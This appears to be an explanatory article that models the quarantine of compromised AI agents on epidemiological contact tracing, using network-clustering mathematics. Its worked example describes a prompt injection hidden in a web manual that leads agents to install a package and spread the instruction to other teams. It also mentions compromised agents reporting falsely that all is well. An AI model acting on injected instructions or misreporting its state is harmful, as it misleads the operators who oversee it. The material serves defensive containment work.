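# Quarantining compromised AI agents by tracing their messages: does grouping agents into teams help?

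## Agent teams, message contacts and contact tracing

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It takes a request, calls tools such as a web browser or a code runner, reads the results and chooses what to do next. Companies now run agents in teams that divide up a job and message one another, and a fault in one agent can spread to the others through those messages. Health services have long used contact tracing for a similar problem. Staff find the people whom a patient may have infected and keep them apart from others until the danger has passed. The equivalent for agents is to search the message records for every agent that read a faulty output and stop those agents before they pass it on. How much searching and stopping this takes depends partly on which agents are in contact with each other, and therefore on how a company arranges its teams.

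### One corrupted manual and ten agents

Suppose a software company runs ten agents. Five form a coding team, in which a planner splits the work into tasks, three workers carry them out and a reviewer checks the results. All five read and write one shared notes file. Another four, a planner, two writers and a checker, form a team that produces the customer documentation. The tenth, a release agent, tells each team's planner what the other team has finished. An agent that exchanges messages with more than one team, as the release agent does, is called a bridge agent.

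At 10:00 the first worker opens a supplier's manual on the web. An attacker has hidden an instruction in it to install a certain package and to note that the project requires it. The worker does both. At 10:05 the other two workers read the notes file. The second installs the package in its own part of the code. The third doesn't act on the note because its task involves no packages. The reviewer approves the code because it matches the notes. At 10:15 the planner reads the notes and sends the release agent a progress summary that mentions the package. The release agent forwards the summary to the documentation planner. By 10:30 one of the writers has a draft that tells customers to install the package, although no agent in the documentation team has opened the manual.

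The company is fictional, but the arrangement is realistic. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the coding company Cursor ran hundreds of agents on one project. Planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Fortune (2026) reported on the experiment that January. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, users of the coding tool Claude Code can switch on an experimental team feature, in which a lead session assigns work and its teammates share a task list and message each other directly.

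### Tainted and compromised agents

The hidden sentence in the manual is a prompt injection, text from an untrusted source that takes over an agent's behaviour. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness to how a model receives its input. An ordinary program has separate entry points for different kinds of input, whereas an agent keeps the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of its tools in a single context. Only textual markers separate them, and the model processes everything as one sequence. It can therefore treat a line in a manual as an order from the user. An injection is direct if the attacker types it into the conversation and indirect if it sits in a web page, an email or a file. Of the 37 attack papers Wang and colleagues collected, 20 dealt with indirect injection.

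Content can be corrupted without an attacker. If the manual had been out of date, the wrong version number would have travelled by the same route.

An agent is tainted once it has read corrupted content, and it is also compromised if it acts on that content or passes it on. Adoption is the step from tainted to compromised. By 10:30, eight of the company's ten agents are tainted, and seven of those, all but the third worker, are compromised. Adoption is hard to spot because it can look like normal work. The code planner and the release agent were compromised while summarising and forwarding messages, which is their job. A log of who read what is enough to identify the tainted agents, but to find the compromised ones, someone has to check what each agent did afterwards.

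Message contact connects the agents, which occurs when one agent's output enters another's context, either directly or through a shared file, memory or tool. In an experiment reported in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026), four agents with separate contexts formed a chain from planner to validator, and the experimenters injected contamination only at the planner. Any contamination further down the chain must therefore have passed between agents, through messages, returned tool calls or a shared registry. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) add in *When Child Inherits* that a new subagent may be contaminated before it reads any messages, because it may start with a copy of its parent's memory, including malicious instructions.

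The medical definition is about as broad. In its guideline on contact tracing, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2024) counts exposure to either an infected person or a contaminated environment as contact. Touching a patient's clothes or sheets, which are comparable to the agents' shared notes file, was enough under the Ebola rules that the guideline cites from the Democratic Republic of Congo.

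### Tracing forward and backward

Forward tracing starts from a known case and looks for the people to whom it may have spread. Not all of them will be infected, so health services have to choose how broadly to define a contact. WHO explains that a sensitive definition finds nearly every infected person but also puts healthy people under watch, while a specific one avoids watching healthy people but misses some who are infected. Anyone tracing agents faces the same choice. Stopping every tainted agent would needlessly take the third worker out of service, but stopping only agents that have visibly misbehaved would leave the release agent running.

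Backward tracing looks for the source that infected the case. *The value of manual backward contact tracing to control COVID-19 in practice* describes a version, from a Dutch pilot in 2021, in which tracers then work forward from that source to reach people the first case never met. Terminology varies, however. WHO regards contact tracing as forward by nature and assigns the search for a source to case investigation.

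Tracing an infection backward, from a patient to whoever infected them, tends to find the large spreaders. Suppose one patient infected three people and another infected one. If you pick one of the four people they infected at random, there is a three in four chance that the first patient was the source. *The effectiveness of backward contact tracing in networks* (Kojaku, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in networks generally, following an infection forward reaches people roughly in proportion to their number of contacts, k, whereas following it back reaches them roughly in proportion to k².

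How much backward tracing helps in practice is less settled. Kojaku and colleagues called it "profoundly more effective" based on simulations. *Comparing the efficiency of forward and backward contact tracing* (2022) accepts the sampling argument but argues that those simulations systematically overestimate what tracing achieves. *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control* (Bradshaw, Alley and colleagues, 2021) used a separate model of COVID-19 and found that tracing in both directions more than doubled the reduction in spread achieved by forward tracing alone.

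In the software company example, suppose a monitoring program flags the install line in the writer's draft at 10:30. Forward tracing from the writer finds no other agents, because none have read the draft yet. Backward tracing leads from the writer to the documentation planner, the release agent, the code planner, the notes file, the first worker and finally the manual. Forward tracing from the first worker then finds the second worker, the third worker and the reviewer, which were not on the backward path.

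Such a search needs a provenance graph, a running record of which agent produced each piece of data and which agents read it. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a containment system built around one. Agents are easier to trace than patients in one respect. Kojaku and colleagues note that for most diseases, nobody can tell in practice who infected whom. A message, however, has a sender, a reader and a time, so an agent that last read the first worker's notes at 9:50 can be ruled out.

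Tracing an attack back to its origin isn't enough to decide which agents to stop. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) simulates a security team of four agents that receives a phishing email with embedded instructions. Without monitoring, the agents trust each other's outputs, add the sender to the list of approved addresses and release the quarantined mail. With monitoring, an auditing model inspects the change to the list, traces it to the injected text, blocks the change and isolates the threat-intelligence agent making it. But the triage agent had taken in the email first, so a contact tracer would want to check that agent too.

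### What quarantine means for an agent

In public health, isolation is for people who are sick, and quarantine is for people who were exposed and may turn out to be healthy (CDC, *About Quarantine and Isolation*). Modellers often drop this distinction. *Effectiveness of Contact Tracing on Networks with Cliques* (Rizi, Keating and colleagues, 2023) puts both groups in one compartment because neither can infect anyone while inside it. This simplification also suits agents, because the same control stops a compromised agent and one that was only exposed. Quarantining an agent means stopping it from sending messages or acting until somebody has checked, reset or released it.

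An operator can do this in several ways. Pausing the agent stops everything at once, but the corrupted line is still in its context when it resumes. Blocking its output lets it keep working while its messages wait in a queue, so little is lost if it proves to be clean. Withdrawing the second worker's permissions would prevent it from installing anything, but it could still recommend the package to its teammates. Airlock's default quarantine combines these measures by pausing the agent, revoking its outgoing access and holding what it has produced.

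Resetting the agent goes further. An early design for cyber-defence software, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018), includes a scenario in which one defensive agent receives a message with an invalid signature from another, quarantines the sender and overwrites it with a clean copy. Resetting a language-model agent would mean clearing its context and any stored memory, which discards the morning's good work along with the bad. The notes file also needs to be quarantined, because if it still contains the line about the package, the fresh agent will take in that line on its first reading and the reset will fail.

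### Announcing the decision

A quarantine does little good if it is recorded only in the monitor, because the planner will keep sending tasks to the suspect worker. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a prototype in which monitoring agents, called sentinels, raise alerts and a coordinator decides on quarantine. Only components that read the shared conversation channel had access to the decision, and each new dashboard or control program needed its own connection.

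In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for such announcements. It is a first draft that no standards body has yet adopted. Agents and monitors report to one status server, which sends every change to all subscribers. If a sentinel suspects an injection in the first worker's output, it sets that worker's state to "under-review" and attaches a short reason code. The coordinator compares the alert with other alerts and with the worker's recent condition, then sets the state back to "normal", to "sandboxed" (running with reduced permissions) or to "quarantined". The programs that hand out work see the change and stop sending tasks to the worker, and the operator may cancel the credential the worker uses to report.

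A compromised agent can keep sending well-formed reports that all is well, so Gosmar and colleagues rank the operator above the monitor and the monitor above the agent. A state set at one level can be cleared only at the same level or a higher one, which means the agent cannot clear a state set by the monitor or the operator.

ASP transmits the decision, but other components have to enforce it. It also doesn't help find the contacts, because its events omit message content and don't list readers. Nobody has yet measured how long a decision takes to reach every observer in the sentinel system. The delay matters because a quarantine order that reaches the release agent at 10:20, after the agent has forwarded the summary, is too late to protect the documentation team.

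### Cliques, trees and the reproduction number

A clique is a group in which every member is in direct contact with every other. The code team is a clique because all five agents read the same notes file. Clustering measures how close an agent and its contacts are to forming a clique, as the share of pairs of its contacts that are in contact with each other. For the first worker, the share is 1. For the code planner, it is 0.6, because its five contacts form ten pairs and the release agent has no contact with the planner's four teammates, which leaves six pairs in contact. In a tree-like network, which has almost no short loops, clustering is close to zero.

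Rizi and colleagues compare networks that differ only in clustering. For example, consider a central dot joined by lines to six outer dots. Clustering around the centre is the share of the 15 possible pairs of outer dots that are joined to each other. In a tree, none of these pairs is joined, so clustering is 0. If the outer dots are joined in three separate pairs, the centre belongs to three triangles, or cliques of three, and clustering is 3/15, or 0.2. If the outer dots are instead divided into two groups of three, with all the dots in each group joined to each other, the centre belongs to two cliques of four and clustering is 6/15, or 0.4. The centre has six contacts in all three cases.

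Three quantities describe an outbreak on such a network. The transmission probability, p, is the chance that one contact with an infected person or compromised agent passes on the infection or fault. The tracing probability, α, is the chance that a contact of a case is found and quarantined before passing anything on. The effective reproduction number, R_e, is the average number of new active cases that one case produces while control measures are in force, and the outbreak dies out when R_e is below 1.

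On a tree-like network where everyone has r contacts, the three fit together simply. One of a case's contacts is the one it caught the fault from, which leaves r − 1 to infect. Each of those becomes an active case if transmission succeeds and tracing fails. With six contacts, p = 0.5 and α = 0.6:

R_e = p × (1 − α) × (r − 1) = 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 1

Without tracing, each case would produce 2.5 others. Tracers have to catch more than 60 per cent of contacts in time to stop the outbreak, or more than 80 per cent if every contact transmits (p = 1).

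The formula assumes that there are no short loops, but cliques contain them. In a clique, a contact that the first case failed to infect may still catch the fault from a teammate, and a contact that the first round of tracing missed may be found when a teammate develops the fault. Rizi and colleagues find that in their model, clique structure helps tracing more than it helps the fault spread, especially when cliques are large.

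The question for agents is whether arranging them in cliques, with the number of contacts per agent held fixed, lowers the tracing effort needed to stop spread. This can be tested by holding r and p fixed and checking whether the smallest α that brings R_e down to 1 falls as the contact network changes from a tree to triangles to cliques of four. Tracing would not account for all of a fall, because cliques slow an outbreak even when nobody traces, as some transmissions reach members whom a teammate has already infected. Also, α captures only part of the tracing effort, since it measures how reliably tracers find contacts but not how many healthy agents they stop along the way.

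A company reorganising its agents will also seldom hold the number of contacts fixed. Cursor first had its agents coordinate as equals through a shared file, where each could see what all the others were doing. In the later design, workers did not coordinate with one another, although they still pushed their code to a common branch. Lin's reasons for the change concerned productivity, since twenty agents using the shared file had slowed to the output of two or three. Such a change alters both clustering and the number of contacts. Even where cliques make tracing easier, a team in which everyone reads everything may have added enough contacts to cancel the gain.

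## A model in which cliques make tracing more effective

In the earlier tree-like example, with six contacts per person and p = 0.5, tracers had to catch 60 per cent of contacts to stop the outbreak. Solving the equations Rizi and colleagues published for their model gives about 53 per cent if the contacts form triangles and about 42 per cent if they form cliques of four. Most of the drop comes from cliques slowing the infection, which they would do without tracing. The rest comes from tracing, because quarantining a healthy person in a clique can be useful.

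### The network and the rules

Everyone in the network has r contacts and belongs to several cliques of the same size, c. Each clique supplies c − 1 contacts, so a person belongs to n_c = r/(c − 1) cliques. Someone with six contacts could belong to six cliques of two (single links), three cliques of three or two cliques of four. To build the network, Rizi and colleagues assign people to groups at random and then link everyone who shares a group. In a large network, two groups almost never share more than one member, so the groups connect to each other in a tree-like way, although each group of three or more contains short loops.

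Everyone also belongs to at least two groups. If a company's agent teams were set up this way, every agent would be a bridge agent, but the software company described earlier has only one.

In each time step, every active case exposes each of its healthy contacts. An exposed contact catches the infection with probability p, and tracers quarantine the contact with probability α. The two events are independent, so tracers are equally likely to quarantine infected and healthy contacts. After one step, the case recovers and cannot infect anyone again. Tracers don't trace the contacts of people in quarantine, even if those people are infected.

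With p = 0.5 and α = 0.55, an exposed contact has a 22.5 per cent chance of becoming an active case, meaning that the infection succeeds and tracing fails. It has a 27.5 per cent chance of being infected but quarantined, and the same chance of being healthy but quarantined. In the remaining 22.5 per cent of cases, it is neither infected nor quarantined.

### Why it can help to quarantine a healthy contact

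On a tree-like network, a healthy contact gains nothing from quarantine, because the only nearby case is the one that exposed it, and that exposure has already failed to infect it. All the benefit of tracing comes from catching infected contacts, so α appears only once in the formula for the tree, R_e = p(1 − α)(r − 1).

In a clique, a contact that stays healthy after one exposure may face another. In the software company, suppose tracers miss the second worker, which installed the package, but quarantine the third, which had read the note without acting on it. The quarantine was not needed for that first exposure, but it blocks an indirect route to the third worker. The second worker is still running, and its next entry in the notes file could otherwise persuade the third to install the package.

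### Counting cliques instead of people

The tree formula fails here because a person's risk depends on what has already happened to the rest of the clique. Rizi and colleagues deal with this by counting cliques in each possible condition, a method they take from Keating, Gleeson and O'Sullivan (2021), in *A multi-type branching process method for modelling complex contagion on clustered networks*. A clique of three with at least one active case can be in four states:

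- State 1: one active case and two healthy members.
- State 2: one active case, one healthy member and one removed member.
- State 3: two active cases and one removed member.
- State 4: one active case and two removed members.

"Removed" covers both recovery and quarantine, since neither group can spread the infection. For r = 6, each person belongs to three triangles. Someone who catches the infection in one triangle carries it into the other two, so each new active case creates two new cliques in state 1. The next-generation matrix lists how many cliques of each kind one clique produces, on average, in the following step. These are its non-zero entries:

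| From | To | Expected number | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | State 1 | 4p(1 − α) | Either contact becomes active and carries the infection into two new cliques |
| State 2 | State 1 | 2p(1 − α) | The last healthy member becomes active and does the same |
| State 1 | State 2 | 2p(1 − α)²(1 − p) | One contact becomes active, and the other escapes both infection and quarantine |
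| State 1 | State 3 | p²(1 − α)² | Both contacts become active |
| State 1 | State 4 | 2αp(1 − α) | One contact becomes active and the other goes into quarantine |
| State 2 | State 4 | p(1 − α) | The last healthy member becomes active |

States 3 and 4 have no healthy members left, so they produce nothing further and drop out of the calculation. Write x₁ and x₂ for the numbers of cliques in states 1 and 2. Once an outbreak has settled into steady growth or decline, both numbers change by the same factor in each step. Calling that factor R_e gives two equations:

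R_e × x₁ = 4p(1 − α) × x₁ + 2p(1 − α) × x₂

R_e × x₂ = 2p(1 − α)²(1 − p) × x₁

Substituting the second into the first leaves a quadratic equation, whose positive solution is

R_e = 2p(1 − α) × [1 + √(1 + (1 − α)(1 − p))]

In matrix terms, this is the leading eigenvalue. *Why the Spectral Radius?* (Brouwer, 2022) explains geometrically why it marks the epidemic threshold. The eigenvalue is also the number of new active cases per case, because the number of cliques in state 1 is always n_c − 1 times the number of active cases, so the two grow at the same rate.

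At p = 0.5 and α = 0.55, the term outside the brackets is 0.45 and the square root is about 1.107, so R_e is about 0.95. On the tree-like network, the same values give 0.5 × 0.45 × 5 = 1.125. Tracing 55 per cent of contacts would therefore end the outbreak on the network of triangles but not on the tree-like one.

### What the simulations add

Rizi and colleagues checked the calculation on simulated networks of about 100,000 people, with 10,000 runs for each setting. To estimate R_e, they infected one person at random and counted how many others each case infected, generation by generation. The average settled by the third generation. To find the threshold, they looked for the value of p at which outbreak size varied most from run to run.

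The simulated values of R_e were close to the calculated ones for cliques of 2, 3 and 4, and also in a second set of networks with 30 contacts per person and cliques of 6, 11 and 16. Larger cliques raised the threshold value of p slightly without tracing, and much more with half of all contacts traced.

The simulations follow the same rules as the equations. They confirm that the algebra is sound and that its approximations introduce little error in a large network, but they don't test whether real outbreaks or real agents follow those rules.

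### How much of the gain comes from tracing

Without tracing (α = 0), the formula gives an R_e of 2.22 for triangles and 2.5 for the tree at p = 0.5. Tracing at α = 0.55 then multiplies R_e by 0.43 in triangles and by 0.45 on the tree. Rizi and colleagues do not divide the gain in this way, but these numbers follow from their matrix by algebra. By this calculation, tracing is only slightly more effective in triangles, and most of their advantage exists without it.

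Other work supports the finding that cliques slow an infection by themselves. Gleeson, Melnik and Hackett (2009), in *How clustering affects the bond percolation threshold in complex networks*, compared three ways of adding clustering to random networks in which everyone has the same number of contacts. All three raised the transmission probability an infection needs to spread widely. For six contacts arranged in triangles, the calculated threshold rises by 7 per cent, from 0.2 to 0.214. It rises because links between teammates who are already infected cannot cause new infections.

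Clustering raises the threshold only when the compared networks are otherwise alike. Miller (2009) points out in *Percolation in clustered networks* that some clustered networks have a lower threshold than random ones in which people have the same numbers of contacts. Miller attributes this to well-connected people mixing mainly with each other, and shows that clustering still raises the threshold when the comparison network has the same mixing.

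Miller's work also shows that the figure of 2.22 depends on how infections are counted. Rizi and colleagues count new cases per time step. Miller credits every infection inside a triangle to the member who brought it in, even when one of the other two members infected the other. Without tracing, Miller's count gives 4p(1 + p − p²) for this network. At p = 0.5 this equals 2.5, the same as on the tree, which would suggest that triangles have no effect until tracing starts. Both counts are valid, and they agree on when the reproduction number crosses 1, so comparing thresholds is a safer way to split the gain.

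One way to do so is to imagine tracers who keep infected contacts in quarantine but release healthy ones before the next step. This changes only one entry that matters for growth, the expected number of moves from state 1 to state 2. It becomes 2p(1 − α)(1 − p), because a healthy contact no longer has to escape tracing to be exposed again. R_e is then proportional to 1 − α, as it is on the tree, so any advantage left over the tree must come from slower spread. The table shows the share of contacts that tracers must catch to stop an outbreak when everyone has six contacts, both for these tracers and for those in the original model, who hold everyone they catch.

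| Clique size | p = 0.5, healthy contacts released | p = 0.5, healthy contacts held | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (tree-like) | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 55% | 53% | 75% |
| 4 | 47% | 42% | 67% |

At p = 0.5, slower spread accounts for about two thirds of the improvement in triangles and nearly three quarters in cliques of four. Holding healthy contacts accounts for the rest.

When every contact transmits, holding healthy contacts contributes nothing. An infection that enters a clique reaches all the other members in a single step, so nobody is left to protect from a second exposure. Each new active case then exposes c − 1 people in each of its n_c − 1 other cliques, and

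R_e = (1 − α)(n_c − 1)(c − 1)

The share of contacts that tracers must catch is therefore 1 − 1/[(n_c − 1)(c − 1)]. Cliques still help, as the last column of the table shows, but only because of wasted links; tracing reduces spread by the same proportion as on a tree. This case matters for agents because a fault that almost every reader adopts would behave similarly. The experiments described later give measured adoption rates.

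Rizi and colleagues emphasise that the advantage of cliques grows as tracing improves, and the thresholds confirm this. When tracers catch half of all contacts, an infection needs p = 0.4 to keep spreading on the tree and about 0.47 in triangles, a difference of 18 per cent, compared with 7 per cent without tracing. But part of this increase has little to do with quarantining healthy contacts. An infection that can survive heavy tracing must have a high transmission probability, so it wastes more links. If tracers released healthy contacts at once, the difference would still be about 11 per cent.

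### Forecasts based on a tree

In a network of cliques, tracing slows an infection more than a health service would predict by taking the speed of spread without tracing and reducing it by the share of contacts caught. Rizi and colleagues put the error in that forecast at up to about 20 per cent for cliques of four, with six contacts per person and p = 0.5, and up to about 50 per cent for cliques of sixteen, with thirty contacts per person and p = 0.1.

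The forecast starts from the correct untraced reproduction number for the clique network, so it already includes the slower spread. Its error therefore measures only the extra benefit of holding healthy contacts. The error is largest when tracing is so thorough that the outbreak is already dying quickly. When tracing is just thorough enough to stop an outbreak in cliques of four, the matrix gives an error of only about 8 per cent.

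Clique size therefore affects the decision less than the headline figures suggest, at least for small teams. Larger cliques do reduce the number of people quarantined. At the threshold with p = 0.5, tracers quarantine about 3 people per active case on the tree, 2.2 in triangles and 1.5 in cliques of four. The number falls because, in larger cliques, tracers catch a smaller share of contacts and each case has fewer untouched contacts to begin with.

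All these comparisons hold the number of contacts fixed at six. Suppose instead that a company reorganises a tree-like arrangement, in which each agent has four contacts, into cliques of four, in which each agent has six. At a transmission probability of p = 0.5, the share of contacts that tracers have to catch rises from 33 to 42 per cent, because the two extra contacts outweigh the benefit of the cliques. At p = 1, the two effects cancel out and the share stays at 67 per cent.

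Larger teams raise the number of contacts further. If everyone belongs to two cliques of ten, each person has eighteen contacts, and tracers have to catch 89 per cent of them at p = 1. A tree with eighteen contacts would require 94 per cent, so the cliques still help. If each person stays in two cliques and the cliques grow, the share of contacts that tracers can safely miss approaches twice the share for a tree with the same number of contacts, but both shares shrink towards zero.

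### Repeated exposure

Rizi and colleagues offer another way to understand the result. Every exposure to an active case comes with an attempt at tracing. To catch the infection at the k-th exposure and remain active, a person must have escaped k attempts, which has probability (1 − α)^k, and the infection must then succeed. The chance is therefore

p(1 − α)^k

With p = 0.5 and α = 0.55, it is 22.5 per cent at the first exposure, 10 per cent at the second and under 5 per cent at the third. Each successive exposure is less dangerous because it gives tracers another opportunity.

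This formula gives a slightly higher reproduction number than the full model because it returns contacts who were both infected and quarantined to the healthy pool, where they can catch the infection again. In the worked example, it gives 0.97 instead of 0.95. The error is on the cautious side, and it grows with the clique size and the tracing probability.

Keating and colleagues originally developed the method for the opposite situation, in which behaviour spreads through a social network and people are more likely to adopt a habit after seeing several friends adopt it. If agents respond to repetition in this way, reinforcement would work against the decline that tracing produces. A second teammate repeating the instruction to install a package could be more persuasive than the first, and such repetition is most likely in cliques.

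### Which assumptions matter

The model leaves out a lot, and under other assumptions clustering can weaken tracing. Some of its simplifications are harmless. For example, it makes quarantine permanent, which no operator would want for a healthy agent. When Rizi and colleagues shortened quarantine to a single time step, nothing changed for triangles, because the teammate who could have infected a healthy member has recovered by the time that member returns. In cliques of four, the infection can pass through two teammates in turn and still be active when the healthy member returns, but this is so rare that the threshold barely changes. Letting people leave quarantine at random, with a 40 per cent chance in each step, also made little difference.

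Network size is more of a concern for agents, because many agent systems have fewer than 100 members. The equations assume an unlimited population in which an infection never returns through a long chain of contacts. In simulations without tracing, Keating and colleagues found that the method worked well for networks of 1,000 and 10,000 members, but large outbreaks were more common than predicted in networks of 100.

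A stronger assumption is that every active case triggers tracing. In the model, a case can infect its contacts only in the same step in which tracers look for them, so no case goes unnoticed. A compromised agent whose output looks normal would violate this assumption. *To trace or not to trace* (de Meijere, Pugliese and colleagues, 2026) models an epidemic in which some infected people recover without health services ever detecting them, and only those who receive treatment lead tracers to others. If health services detect too few cases, no amount of tracing can contain the epidemic. With six contacts per person and a basic reproduction number of 2.5, the paper's formula puts the minimum at about 11 per cent of cases. Even above that minimum, detecting half of all cases instead of every case more than doubles the rate at which tracers have to work, if each treated case leads to tracing for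 about as long as an infection lasts.

de Meijere and colleagues leave clustering out, so their results don't reveal whether cliques would soften the problem. Rizi and colleagues suggest that they might, because tracers could reach an unnoticed case through a teammate whose infection they did detect. Their own model has no unnoticed cases with which to test the idea.

The model's other serious omission is delay. A single number, α, accounts for everything that can go wrong with tracing, including forgotten contacts, slow notification and people who ignore instructions to stay at home. Each attempt either fully succeeds or fails. De Meijere and colleagues modelled tracing and infection as happening at the same time, and found that assuming instant tracing can understate the required effort by orders of magnitude. In the example with a reproduction number of 2.5 and every case detected, the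 true rate is 3.5 times what the instant-tracing formula gives.

A quarantine can partly fail in a team of agents. The order might reach the second worker after it has written to the notes file but before it has messaged anyone outside the team. The quarantine then protects the outside contacts but not the teammates, so no single value of α describes both.

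## Models in which clustering can weaken tracing

Rizi and colleagues gave all their networks the same transmission probability, assumed nobody could be infected twice, and quarantined healthy contacts along with infected ones. In some models with different assumptions, tracing achieves less on a clustered network than on a tree-like one. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers hold different things equal when they compare two networks.

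### When recovered people can be infected again

*The Impact of Contact Tracing in Clustered Populations* (House and Keeling, 2010) models a sexually transmitted infection that treatment cures without giving immunity. Infected people seek treatment at a rate g. Treatment stops them from infecting others and starts the tracing of their contacts. Tracing affects only infected contacts, and each one found leads tracers to further infected contacts. Once tracing around a person ends, that person is healthy but can catch the infection again. Similarly, an agent that an operator resets could be compromised again if it goes back to work with access to the same corrupted file.

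In this model, tracing ends about a thousand times sooner than an average infection, so people become susceptible again almost at once and quarantine gives them no lasting protection.

Everyone has four contacts, and clustering varies from 0 to 0.5. For each level of clustering, House and Keeling set the transmission rate so that half the population was infected before tracing began. To see what this does, let m be the average number of infected contacts that an infected person has. The other 4 − m contacts are healthy. If prevalence is steady, each infected person infects one other on average before seeking treatment, so the transmission rate across a single link, τ, has to satisfy

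τ = g/(4 − m)

Clustering raises m, because people in the same group tend to infect each other. This helps tracers, who find more infected people around each treated case. But under the formula, the transmission rate τ has to rise too. If clustering raises m from 2.3 to 2.5, tracers have about 9 per cent more infected contacts to find per case, but τ rises by 13 per cent. Anyone they miss then infects others in the group faster, including the people just treated.

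Which effect is stronger depends on how successful tracing is and when the result is measured. House and Keeling started from equilibrium, switched tracing on and counted infections after 0.1 and 1 generation, where a generation is the average time before an infected person seeks treatment. For a sexually transmitted infection, they equate 0.1 generations with months and 1 generation with years. Clustering had made tracing more effective after 1 generation, but after 0.1 generations it helped at some rates of tracing success and hurt at others.

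They also tracked infection over time at two levels of tracing. When tracers found 15 per cent of contacts, infection was lower in the clustered network throughout. When tracers found 65 per cent, they eventually eliminated the infection, but the clustered network had more infection than the unclustered one at first and less later. The equations also show a second reversal near the end, when so few cases remain that chance largely determines the outcome. The simulations did not reproduce this reversal.

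There is therefore no single tracing success rate at which clustering stops helping and starts to do harm. In this model, clustering always helped when tracing success was low, and did harm only when tracing was highly effective. The evidence is also weaker for strongly clustered networks, because the method used to build the simulated networks reached a clustering of only about 0.3, and results above that come from the equations alone.

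Clustering may weaken tracing even without reinfection. House and Keeling mention preliminary work on other settings, including diseases that leave lasting immunity, in which the effect could be considerable, but they give no results from it.

### When tracers look only for the infector

Kryven and Stegehuis (2020), in *Contact tracing in configuration models*, studied a form of backward tracing for an infection that nobody catches twice. In their main example, each infected person has a 20 per cent chance of reporting the infection and going into quarantine before infecting anyone. A person who reports has a 60 per cent chance of naming their infector. A named infector also goes into quarantine, but so late that this prevents only 10 per cent of their onward infections.

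They compared two networks in which everyone has four contacts, arranged either as single links or as two triangles. The transmission probability p was the same on both. They defined effectiveness as the drop in the share of the population that a large outbreak infects, and found that the better network for tracing changes with p. Their text gives no numerical range, but solving their equations produces these outbreak sizes:

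| p | Tree-like, no measures | Tree-like, with measures | Triangles, no measures | Triangles, with measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 40% | 75% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 99% | 74% | 99% | 73% |

The measures achieve more on the tree-like network when p is between about 0.33 and 0.46, and more on the triangles when p is between about 0.46 and 0.7. Above 0.7, the two differ by at most about one percentage point.

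In the range where clustering appears to hurt, it prevents some infections itself, which leaves fewer for tracing to prevent. Without intervention, a large outbreak needs p above 0.33 on the tree-like network and above 0.40 on the triangles. At p = 0.4, the measures prevent nothing in the triangles because the infection never takes off there. The clustered network does not end up with more infections in any of the three rows.

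The comparison also does little to isolate the effect of tracing, because the version with no measures leaves out self-quarantine too. The outbreak threshold can separate the two effects. On the tree-like network, it rises from 0.333 to 0.417 if people who report go into quarantine but name nobody, and only to 0.421 if they also name their infectors. For triangles, the values are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.51. Nearly all of the measured benefit therefore comes from people who report their own infection. Even if infectors went into quarantine as soon as somebody named them, the threshold on the tree-like network would reach only 0.44, because just 12 per cent of infected contacts ever name anyone.

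When a few people had far more contacts than everyone else, the measures achieved more on the tree-like network whatever the value of p, although the gap was smaller. Kryven and Stegehuis suggest that a person with many contacts has probably infected many of them before being traced. A lead agent that messages every worker would pose the same problem.

### When tracing is no faster than the spread

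House and Keeling's tracers work almost instantly. de Meijere and colleagues dropped that assumption, and their formula shows what slower tracing costs. In their model, a share q of infected people would seek treatment if nobody traced them, and the rest recover unnoticed. A treated person traces each infected contact at a rate c and stops tracing at a rate a. Both rates are relative to the average length of an infection, so a = 1 means that tracing around a case lasts about as long as an infection does. With r contacts per person and a basic reproduction number R₀ (the reproduction number without tracing), the outbreak dies out if c exceeds

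c* = (a + R₀)(R₀ − 1)/F, where F = [R₀(rq − 1) + 1 − q]/(rR₀)

An earlier model by Eames and Keeling assumed that every case triggers tracing and that tracing is much faster than the disease. Under these assumptions, the first bracket reduces to *a*. The extra R₀ reflects infections that occur while tracers are still working, and it matters most for fast-spreading diseases.

In the earlier example with every case detected (six contacts, R₀ = 2.5 and a = 1), c* is 6.3 instead of 1.8. The chance of finding an infected contact before tracing around the case ends is c/(c + a), so tracers need to find 86 per cent of these contacts instead of 64 per cent.

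Cases that never trigger tracing raise the minimum tracing rate further, as the earlier example with half of cases detected showed. de Meijere and colleagues also studied a stricter rule, under which tracers can reach an infected person only if two of that person's contacts are known cases. They meant it to represent people who ignore a single warning, or who change their behaviour only after hearing from several friends. The table gives the minimum tracing rate under each rule, again with six contacts, R₀ = 2.5 and a = 1. Under the stricter rule, the rate applies to each pair of contacts who are known cases.

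| Share of cases that seek treatment (q) | One known contact is enough | Two known contacts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.3 | 33 |
| 50% | 14 | 270 |
| 20% | 61 | No rate is enough |

The share of cases that must seek treatment for tracing to work at all rises from about 11 to 23 per cent. The stricter rule works only if two known contacts are tracing at the same time, so it fails if each case stops tracing too soon, however quickly tracers act in the meantime. When both rules operated together, outbreaks were slightly smaller than the rules' separate effects would suggest.

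An operator might want a two-contact rule for agents because it would keep more healthy agents running. In the software company, the operator would stop the third worker only after finding that two of its teammates were compromised. The model measures how much such a rule weakens tracing but not this benefit, because its tracers never quarantine healthy people. It also assumes that a person's contacts are not connected to each other. In a clique, two contacts of the same case are more likely to be infected at around the same time, so the rule could weaken tracing less there, but nobody has calculated how much less.

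### What each comparison holds fixed

Three of these models compare clustered and unclustered networks, and all three give everyone the same number of contacts. They differ in what else they hold constant.

| Model | Also held fixed | What clustering changes before tracing starts | Whom tracers remove | Effect of clustering on tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rizi and colleagues | Transmission probability | Infection spreads more slowly | Infected and healthy contacts | Helps |
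| House and Keeling | Prevalence | Transmission rate has to be higher | Infected contacts | Helps when tracing success is low, mixed when it is high |
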